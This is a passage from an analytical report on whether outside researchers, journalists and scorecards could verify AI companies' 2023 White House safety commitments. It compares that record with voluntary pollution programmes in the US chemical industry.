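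Miller thought that the red-teaming reports, the government institutes' tests and the bug bounties might be enough to meet the pledge on outside discovery of flaws, but it was less clear that they would satisfy the EU's AI Act, which by Miller's account requires third-party audits. Because of that requirement, it stood out that no company used the word "audit" in its answer.

Both journalists got companies to put their claims on record, so someone can later check those claims against other evidence. But asking a company what it has done to keep a promise invites a list of its best work. A company that used outside testers on three models but not on a fourth could truthfully describe only the three. Companies would have found it harder to answer a request for a list of every major release since July 2023, with the outside tester's name and the test dates for each. They could have refused that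 request too, but readers would have learned something from the refusal.

### What the bug bounties left out

Companies publish the rules of their bug bounty programmes so that outsiders know which flaws qualify for a reward. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch, told Transformer in July 2024 that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. He said the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important safety concerns such as jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse. Under rules like these, a researcher could expect a reward for finding a way to read other customers' conversations, but not for getting the model to explain how to make a weapon.

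This probably didn't break the pledge. The White House text mentions "unsafe behaviors" only in the option to set up new bounties, contests or prizes. A company could instead add its AI systems to an existing programme, and the text doesn't specify which kinds of flaw that programme has to cover. Stein-Perlman himself thought that a programme with many such exclusions arguably complied. Overall, he judged that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly.

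Outside checkers disagreed about whether OpenAI's bounty programme covered problems with its models. Stein-Perlman treated their exclusion as a failure to meet the pledge. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on bounties and recorded that the company had expanded its programme to include model issues. A later rule change doesn't obviously explain the difference, since they cite an OpenAI document from 2023 and Stein-Perlman was speaking in 2024. Perhaps they meant different things by a problem with a model, or one of them misread the rules. They disagreed about the best-known signatory, even though this pledge is about the easiest of the eight to check from outside.

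### A precise promise that only insiders could check

In July 2023, OpenAI made another promise, outside the White House commitments, that was much more precise than any of the eight pledges. It announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the next four years.

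In May 2024, days after the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it, Fortune reported that the company had never kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that its share of computing power had never come close to 20 per cent, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

Even this promise was ambiguous. According to Fortune's sources, nobody had told the team whether it would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it at the end. Under the last schedule, OpenAI still had three years to provide the computing power when Fortune published its report. The team no longer existed by then, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have kept its promise, although it could have argued that other safety researchers would use the remainder.

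An auditor could have settled most of this by comparing the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 with the amount the team had used. The company published neither figure, so outsiders lacked the data to apply a fairly clear standard. The bug bounty had a different problem, since outsiders could read its rules but had no clear standard for judging them. As with the rushed testing of GPT-4o, the public learned about the problem because people with inside knowledge talked to a reporter.

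### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The most thorough outside check is a study by Wang and colleagues, which covers all 16 signatories and all eight pledges. It uses 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each based on a short passage of the White House text. Each pledge has two to seven indicators.

A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question required. It got no point if the documents were too vague or the researchers found none. The researchers reviewed hundreds of documents, including blog posts, model cards, technical reports and safety frameworks, and used an AI search tool to look for any they had missed. They accepted evidence up to 31 December 2024.

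The researchers left out leaks, press reports and other people's analysis, so the Washington Post's account of the GPT-4o launch could not lower OpenAI's score. They thought it was fairer to count only a company's own disclosures, because every company could then raise its score by publishing more.

The two scorers each gave a source and a quotation for every answer, and they agreed 75.6 per cent of the time. The whole team then discussed the 117 disputed answers and settled on a final answer for each.

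The criteria were often strict about detail. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but scored zero on the red-teaming pledge. The researchers found no evidence that the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, and could not tell whether the external ones were properly organised. Cohere got the point for external red-teaming because it took part in a single public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce may well have done more testing than Cohere, but Cohere's was easier to recognise under the criteria.

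Elsewhere the researchers were generous, giving credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The researchers judged for themselves whether companies had complied. Meta claimed to have kept the information-sharing pledge by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only if a company shared information that was not already public.

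On model-specific questions, the researchers scored each company on one flagship model, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. The pledges did not always clearly cover that model. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, and the company lost a point because its report on the model gave no results on chemical, biological or nuclear risks. But Phi-4 was a small model, well short of the frontier when Microsoft released it. If "current industry frontier" in the July 2023 text means the frontier on the day of release, Microsoft had not promised to publish a report on Phi-4.

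### The overall results

The 16 companies together earned 256 of the 480 possible points, an average of 53 per cent. (The abstracts of different versions of the paper give 52 and 54 per cent.) OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and 25 divided by 30 is 83 per cent. It missed the points for:

- an insider-threat programme
- a full account of its model's limitations
- a description of the uses its model was suited to
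- empowering its trust and safety team
- helping citizens understand AI

Anthropic followed with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off for evidence, came last with 4 points, or 13 per cent. It got its points for joining the AI Safety Institute Consortium, reporting its models' abilities, and publishing research on safety and on privacy.

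The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. The first group's two extra months to publish documents are unlikely to explain a gap that size, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to what the companies pledged.

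The researchers also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. This largely repeats the comparison between the July and September signatories, since the Forum's six members are the July group without Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the September group's average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that the date of signing mattered less than being a large developer that publishes a lot about its models. Membership also raised scores directly, because the researchers gave each member one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks.

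### The results by pledge

The averages for the eight pledges range from 17 to 92 per cent.

| Pledge | Questions | Average | A result behind the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Two companies showed that they covered all the listed risk areas |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two showed that they shared information with a government |
| Weight security | 3 | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
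| Bug bounties | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 reported their models' abilities |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Two companies showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Social problems and education | 3 | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

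Companies reported some things publicly more often than others, which the average doesn't show. Every company reported what its model could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since describing a model's abilities also helps to sell it. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that dealt with severe risks such as weapons or child safety. Five published the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Both kinds of evidence would help a reader judge whether a model was dangerous, and about a third of the signatories published each.

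Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed full coverage of the red-teaming areas. Stein-Perlman had pointed out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, and the researchers found no evidence of such tests at Microsoft, Meta or Amazon by the end of 2024. Google covered a broad range of risks but lost the point because its report did not address the effects of letting a model use tools and interact with other systems.

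Anthropic and OpenAI were also the only two companies to get the point for sharing information with a government, which they earned through their agreements with the American safety institute. All 16 companies belonged to the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that members used it to share non-public information. The researchers also didn't count software sales to the government by Palantir and others, because a sales contract doesn't show that a company has told officials about the risks of its models.

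Companies claimed more external testing in the MLex survey than the study could confirm from public documents. All seven original signatories told Miller in November 2024 that they tested their systems externally. At the end of December, Wang and colleagues could find adequate public evidence of external red-teaming for four of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft had reported building up its capacity for external red-teaming but had not made clear whether outside experts had tested its models. The researchers found evidence of a programme to detect insider threats only at Anthropic.

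Readers could find documents to confirm only part of what the companies had told MLex. This doesn't mean that the other companies misled Miller. They may have hired outside testers and set up insider-threat programmes without publishing the details, and they had some reason to keep the insider-threat details private.

### Averages that mislead

The average score of 92 per cent for watermarking overstates how well companies kept that 2023 commitment, because the researchers gave half of the signatories full marks automatically. The pledge concerns audio and images, and those eight companies had no flagship model that produced either. Anthropic, for instance, got four points this way.

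The eight companies that had audio or image models averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any pledge. Much of that score reflects real work. Google had developed SynthID, which adds a hidden mark to AI-generated content, and six of the eight sat on the steering committee of an industry group that sets standards for recording where content came from. But Apple, which had said it intended to label AI-generated images, gave no evidence that it had done so and scored zero.

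The automatic passes also raise the overall scores of companies that did poorly on the other questions. Inflection got 11 points in total, four of them for watermarking. On the other 26 questions it got 7 points, or 27 per cent. Apple might have scored higher on this pledge if it had not made an image model.

The paper gives two different averages for weight security, 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower one matches the company scores it reports. Eleven companies scored zero out of three, Amazon and Google scored one each, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored two each. That adds up to 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent.

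An average of 22.9 per cent would require 11 points, and the extra three are Palantir's. In the detailed tables, the researchers gave Palantir full marks automatically because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. In the text, they counted it among the eleven companies with zero and wrote that no company got full marks. Removing the three points leaves the study's overall average at 53 per cent, but the difference matters for this pledge because so few companies scored anything.

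Even the 17 per cent figure needs careful reading, because several companies that scored zero had published the weights of the flagship model the researchers assessed. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.3, IBM's Granite 3.0, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5. The pledge still applied to these companies, which had to protect such models before release, along with any they kept private. But there was little to gain from stealing Llama 3.3 once Meta had released it, and Meta had less reason to explain publicly how it guarded the weights.

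The average for bug bounties is probably too low because of how Wang and colleagues scored it, not because of secrecy. The pledge let companies either start a new programme or extend an existing one, but the two options were scored as separate questions, so a company that chose only one got half marks. Google, for example, scored 50 per cent for extending its existing programme to cover generative AI. If either option had earned full marks, eight of the 16 companies would have passed and the average would have been 50 per cent instead of 34.

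The scoring also gives more weight to pledges with more questions. Public reporting accounts for 7 of the 30 points and bug bounties for 2, although the White House did not rank one above the other. If each pledge counted equally, the average would be slightly below 50 per cent. The order of the companies would stay much the same, with OpenAI first and Apple last, so the main findings don't depend on the weighting.

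### Has disclosure grown since 2024?

Wang and colleagues' evidence stops at the end of 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated their study. The closest later evidence comes from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model adaptable to many tasks.) The index doesn't measure compliance with the 2023 White House pledges, and it covers subjects they don't mention, such as training data and energy use. But six of the 13 companies in the December 2025 edition had signed the pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI.

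The average score in that edition was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. On its face, companies had lost most of their first-year gains.

The real decline was probably smaller. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy, so a company that published the same information could lose points. They also added four companies that scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine averaged about 49, so the four additions may account for roughly half of the fall.

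Some of the other evidence does not depend on how the researchers set their questions. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company did not publish a technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late. Both are changes in what the companies published, and the sixth pledge asks for this kind of report.

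Companies also became less willing to help. The researchers ask each developer to report on its own practices, and 74 per cent of those they contacted agreed in 2024, compared with only 30 per cent in 2025. Some of that fall may be due to a different list of companies, though Anthropic and Mistral both prepared reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to gather those two companies' information themselves.

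Not every signatory became more secretive. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and was the only company to let outsiders such as auditors see its training data. In Wang and colleagues' study it had scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first in that study, but lost 14 points on the index between 2024 and 2025 and finished second to last among the six companies that Stanford CRFM had scored in all three years. These results don't contradict each other, because the two projects measured different things. IBM was unusually open about how it built its models, but it published little about how it tested them for dangerous abilities or protected their weights.

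The index therefore supports only a limited conclusion about the signatories. Meta clearly disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, OpenAI probably did too, and IBM disclosed much more. Anyone repeating Wang and colleagues' study with documents from 2025 would have had less evidence from Meta, including on whether it had tested its newest flagship model as promised.

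## How much could those outside checks establish?

Outside checks established a lot about what companies had published and much less about what they had done. The checks could almost never prove that a company had broken one of the 2023 commitments.

### What a zero means

In the study by Wang and colleagues, a company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no public document that met the criteria. Salesforce, for example, sells insider-threat detection to other businesses, but it scored zero on the insider-threat question because the researchers found no clear sign that it protects its own AI systems this way. Adobe red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but scored zero on internal red-teaming because it did not make clear which risks its testers looked for. Either company may still have been doing everything it was scored on.

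The researchers acknowledge that companies often take old documents offline or bury them deep in their websites, and that only the sixth pledge, on public reporting, is a promise to publish. That pledge accounts for 40 of the study's 224 zeros. The other 184, about four-fifths, concern practices that no company had promised to document in public.

Some of those 184 are still fairly strong evidence. A bounty attracts few reports if outsiders don't know about it, so a company with no visible programme probably didn't have one. Among the 40, a zero usually indicates a shortfall if the model was in scope. In one of the study's clearer but minor failures, OpenAI lost a point because it listed prohibited uses but not suitable ones, and the pledge asks for both.

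The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a newer scorecard, has the same difficulty, although its researchers also sent companies a questionnaire. Seven experts graded nine AI developers on 37 indicators of safety practice. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It did not grade the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose anything about it.

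### What a point means

A point shows that a suitable document exists, but the practice it describes may be weak or unfinished. Anthropic earned the point for an insider-threat programme because its published safety policy refers to one. Readers can't tell from the policy how many people run the programme or whether they would notice someone copying a large file. Anthropic also earned the point for securing its model weights, based on a 2023 document about controls it was still introducing, and the score doesn't show whether it finished introducing them.

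The points that members of the Frontier Model Forum got for sharing information are weaker evidence still, because they rest largely on membership. The members signed their information-sharing agreement only three months after the study's cut-off. They may have exchanged findings informally before then, but membership doesn't prove that they did.

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation, given the stakes.

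### How far the two scorers agreed

The two people who scored the companies for Wang and colleagues gave the same answer 75.6 per cent of the time. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would also agree fairly often, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if two scorers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree.

Calculating kappa requires an assumption, because the paper does not give each scorer's share of yes answers. If each answered yes 53 per cent of the time, as in the final scores, then by chance both would say yes to 28 per cent of the questions (0.53 × 0.53) and no to 22 per cent (0.47 × 0.47), so they would agree on about 50 per cent. Kappa is their actual agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (75.6 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 0.51.

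The scorers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. The researchers call it "substantial", but on a widely used scale for kappa, 0.51 is "moderate" and "substantial" starts at 0.61.

Even 0.51 may be too high, because some questions were much easier to pass than others. All 16 companies passed the question on joining a forum, and none passed the one on helping citizens understand AI. Two scorers who knew how easy each question was, but nothing about the companies, would agree well over half the time. If each scorer's share of yes answers on every question matched the final pass rate, chance agreement would be 68 per cent and kappa only about 0.24. This test is harsher than the usual one, since the scorers had to read the documents to learn which questions were easy.

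The whole team later discussed the disputed answers, so the final scores are probably more reliable than the first-round scores. Still, there were about seven disputes per company, so OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means very little. OpenAI's 21-point lead over Apple surely reflects a real difference in what the two had published. Better agreement between scorers would not have revealed more about the companies' actual conduct, because two people who read the same blog post can agree and still be wrong about what happened inside the company.

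### What a reassuring statement is worth

Published assurances do little to establish whether a company keeps its pledge, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer is 60 per cent confident that a company keeps its pledge to secure its model weights. Imagine 100 such companies, of which 60 comply and 40 do not.

A reassuring statement is easy to write, so suppose that 95 per cent of the compliant companies publish one and 80 per cent of the others do too. That makes 57 statements from compliant companies and 32 from the rest. An observer who reads one of these 89 statements should be 64 per cent confident (57/89) that its publisher complies, only four points more than before reading it.

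Now suppose an inspector examines all 100 companies, and 95 per cent of the compliant ones pass but only 10 per cent of the others. Then 57 compliant companies and 4 non-compliant ones pass, so a company that passes has a 57/61, or 93 per cent, probability of being compliant. Compliant companies pass the inspection no more often than they published statements. The improvement comes entirely from the non-compliant companies, which can easily publish a statement but seldom pass the inspection.

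How much a company's silence should lower an observer's confidence depends on how many compliant companies would normally publish a statement. In the first set of numbers, only 3 compliant companies and 8 others publish nothing, so silence should lower confidence to 27 per cent. But well-run companies have good reasons to say little about security. If only 30 per cent of compliant companies and 20 per cent of the others published a statement, silence would lower confidence from 60 per cent to 57. A score of zero on weight security is probably closer to this second case, though nobody knows the real percentages.

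### The limits of leaks

Leaks are valuable because the company doesn't choose what comes out. They are most convincing when they include documents. In May 2024, the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described an exit agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It barred them for life from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose equity they had already earned.

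OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. A little more than a day after publication, its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity and said the company was changing it. He said he had not known about it. More leaked documents then suggested that he and other executives had signed papers with such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The company's first statement may have been literally true, since a threat can work without being carried out, but only the documents showed that the threat existed.

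The GPT-4o leak was weaker evidence because it relied on three anonymous people's recollections of one week's work on one model. Readers could not judge how much each person had seen or whether that week was typical. Leaks are also a biased sample, because employees who think the testing went well have little reason to call a reporter. A company that rushed one launch out of ten could get the same headline as one that rushed them all. The lack of similar stories about Cohere or Inflection is also weak evidence that they tested carefully, since those companies are smaller and get less press coverage.

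Insiders' complaints can also be too general to compare with a pledge. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a New York Times report in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI. But none of the eight pledges limits how fast a company may develop AI.

### Why insiders stayed quiet

Kokotajlo was free to say this because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, with nearly $2 million in equity at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, but few people would take that risk, and outsiders can't distinguish a former employee who signed and kept quiet from one who saw nothing wrong.

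Kokotajlo was also one of the 13 signatories of the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves.

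They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity. Breaking a voluntary promise, such as the 2023 commitments, is not in itself illegal, so an employee who knew that a company had skipped its outside testing would have had to argue that the company was deceiving consumers. The FTC has not publicly tried that theory on these pledges. Removing the ban on criticism would not have been enough either, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement still covers test plans, access logs and internal results, which are the records that outsiders lack.

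Legal protection for whistleblowers has improved only a little. California's SB 53 protects some people who report safety risks, but only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the range of workers it covers. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

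### Legal risks for outside testers

Researchers can test a released model without help from insiders, but doing so may break the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. To learn whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, for example, a researcher has to ask it, and the terms forbid anyone from asking.

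Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Because the leading models generally require an account, a suspension can end a project. Researchers also feared lawsuits. In 2022 the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition covers security flaws, so tests for bias or dangerous advice may fall outside it. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

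These risks may lead researchers to study milder problems or share their findings only with close contacts, according to Longpre and colleagues, who drew on informal discussions with people who do such testing. So if nobody has published evidence that a model helps with weapons, the model may be safe, or the people able to find out may not have wanted to risk losing their accounts. Some companies ran official access programmes for researchers, but good connections seemed to help applicants get in.

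In March 2024, eight months after the first companies promised to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. A bounty for reporting flaws is worth much less to a researcher who could be banned for finding them.

### Did publicity change what companies did?

Outside checks work well for a few of the pledges. Anyone can read the rules of a bounty programme or see whether a new model has a system card, and a researcher can generate an image and look for the promised watermark. A company that fails one of these checks has probably not kept its pledge, unless the pledge doesn't cover the model in question.

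A check that proves little may still do some good if companies dislike being embarrassed. The best evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The index's researchers began asking companies to submit reports on their own practices between its first edition, in October 2023, and its second, in May 2024. On average, companies published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company scored in both editions disclosed something new. Some also set up internal procedures for answering the researchers.

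This shows that scoring can get companies to disclose more, but not that it can get them to behave more safely. Several companies earned points without changing their practices, by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data. Some of the gains were also temporary. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues noticed that the big developers in the Frontier Model Forum all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. They suspect that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

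The Future of Life Institute's survey has had similarly mixed results. Five companies answered it in 2025, and the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called this a win for transparency. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

The clearest change in conduct followed the Vox article, when OpenAI agreed to rewrite its exit documents. That story had advantages that most outside checks lack. The reporter had seen the agreement, its terms were easy to understand, and OpenAI could fix the problem just by deleting a clause.

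Publicity has done less to stop companies from abandoning expensive promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. These pledges were separate from the 2023 commitments. The reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The retreat was easy to see because the companies had put the pledges in writing.

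### Would companies have done the same anyway?

Even proof that a company kept its promise would not show that the promise made any difference. Wang and colleagues, who include Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, ask whether companies acted differently than they would have without the commitments.

In some cases the pledges clearly did not cause the conduct that earned companies credit. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because of its role in an industry task force, and the researchers' source for that role dates from 2019, four years before the company signed. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 before there was any pledge to do so. Companies also have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do and to guard their weights.

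The pledges may have mattered more for activities that require coordination. Four signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum in the month they signed, though they may already have been planning it. Anthropic later published a page matching each of its commitments to the actions it had taken, so it was at least tracking them.

Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't show whether the pledges had an effect. In the 2025 transparency index, two of the three highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, had never signed the 2023 commitments, and neither had the two lowest, xAI and Midjourney, so signing is a poor guide to how open a company is. But the index mostly measures things outside the commitments, and companies chose whether to sign, so the pledges could still have had some effect.

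Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report what they did about each such commitment, perhaps six months after making it. Each report would also have to list what the company was already doing when it signed, to show what had changed.

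## What do other voluntary programmes show about pledges nobody checks?

Nobody can test whether the AI companies would have behaved differently in 2023 if an inspector had been checking on them. The nearest evidence comes from the American chemical industry. A 1986 law required manufacturing plants to report how much they released of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. When chemical companies later made voluntary promises about pollution, researchers could use these figures to compare them with companies that had made no promises.

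### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

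King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes told companies what to do but not what to achieve. The pollution code called for continuing cuts in waste without saying how large, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the result. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

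King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for the years 1987 to 1996. Members of Responsible Care owned about a third of the plants. A simple comparison of totals would have been unfair, because a large pesticide factory releases more than a small soap factory however well its managers run it. The researchers therefore took three steps:

1. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
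2. They estimated how much a plant of that size, in that line of business, would normally release in that year.
3. They scored the plant on the gap between its actual and expected releases, and tracked how the scores changed.

The companies that joined at the start were dirtier than others in their industry. Over the next six years, members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members. That difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The second test relied only on companies that joined or left during that period. The study is therefore weak evidence that membership did harm, but much better evidence that it didn't speed up improvement.

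Members could still have published impressive figures, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to non-members. They also accept that members may have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported more carefully.

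### What outside certification changed

Andrew King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that the industry at first resisted these findings, then replaced the programme's leadership and brought in outside verification and a system of discipline. In October 2002 the head of Responsible Care told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 members had to hire accredited auditors to certify that system, with the first audits due by the end of 2007.

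Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on average emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. King is more optimistic, and cites research published in 2005 showing that members had become more likely to have environmental systems that reduced toxic waste. Certification began that same year, so the research can't show what certification achieved.

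Two facts in a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues may help explain the disappointing result, although the researchers had expected certification to improve members' performance. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not certify any level of emissions. Government rules also covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, which left less for a voluntary programme to add.

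King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, whose own safety body seems to have done much better. That body twice gave the federal nuclear regulator its assessments of a company. The regulator could inspect for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Nuclear companies also faced less economic competition, so the regulator's involvement may not account for the whole difference.

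Responsible Care closely resembles the 2023 commitments in design, since both list practices without saying how much is enough and leave each company to describe its own compliance. The finding that dirtier companies joined may not apply to AI companies, because the trade association required every member to take part, while AI companies chose individually whether to sign. The lesson about certification probably does apply, because an auditor can confirm that an AI company has an insider-threat programme without showing that the programme would catch a thief.

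### The 33/50 programme

In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals to 33 per cent below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50 per cent below by 1995. The programme, called 33/50, was as voluntary as the White House commitments. Companies set their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them or dropping out. Those that took part got certificates and good publicity.

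The difference was that the law already required plants to report their releases of all 17 chemicals. This gave the EPA a common unit (pounds per year) and a baseline from before the pledges. Companies that stayed out of the programme also had to report, and a company with bad results could not stop reporting.

The EPA (1999) could therefore publish a count of the companies that missed their pledges, which nobody can do for the AI pledges. Of the 1,294 companies that joined, 779 had made pledges that the agency could compare with their 1988 releases. It found that 593 had met or exceeded their pledges and 186 had not. Those 186 had pledged to cut their releases by a total of about 54 million pounds but cut them by about 14 million. The EPA could not score the other 515 companies this way because, for example, some had tied their goals to production levels and others had given no number.

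Responsible Care members had to file the same kind of reports, but their codes contained no numerical target to check the reports against. A reporting duty makes a pledge measurable only if the company has pledged to change something it reports.

Even the 33/50 figures were not verified, because companies estimated their own releases. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that neither the EPA nor the states checked the reported reductions (*Toxic Substances* (1994), on the status of the EPA's efforts). Some of these reductions came only from changes in reporting. When the EPA let plants report ammonium sulfate as ammonia, total reported releases fell by about 400 million pounds without anyone polluting less. Ammonium sulfate was not one of the programme's 17 chemicals, but a plant could also change how it estimated its releases of those.

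### How much of the fall did the programme cause?

Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 55 per cent between 1988 and 1995, and the EPA reached its final goal a year early. How much credit the programme deserves has been disputed ever since.

A second report from the same month, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), examined the EPA's data on the first 596 million pounds of reductions, up to 1992. About 40 per cent had come before the programme started, and about 26 per cent came from companies that never joined. Reported releases of the 17 chemicals the programme targeted fell by 40 per cent, while those of other chemicals fell by 34 per cent.

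The EPA replied, fairly, that the programme should be judged on what happened after it began. In 1991 and 1992 participants cut their releases by about 34 per cent, or 246 million pounds, while non-participants cut theirs by about 22 per cent. But this comparison supports a smaller claim than the headline figure. At the non-participants' rate, participants would still have cut about 160 million pounds, so the pledges would account for under 90 million, or roughly 15 per cent of the total reduction. The true share could be higher, because the EPA believed the programme had also influenced some companies that didn't join. It could be lower if companies joined because they were already planning large cuts.

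One of the 17 chemicals, an ozone-destroying solvent, accounted for a fifth of the fall between 1988 and 1996, and the United States was banning its production under an international treaty. The EPA points out that the chemicals not covered by the ban still fell by half by 1995.

Later statistical work has not settled the matter. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants belonging to companies that had joined. Some of the plants had also made commitments of their own, and these did not cut their releases by more than the others. Bi and Khanna (2012) found that participating plants did cut theirs significantly faster, although the effect weakened in some tests. (The two Khannas are different economists.)

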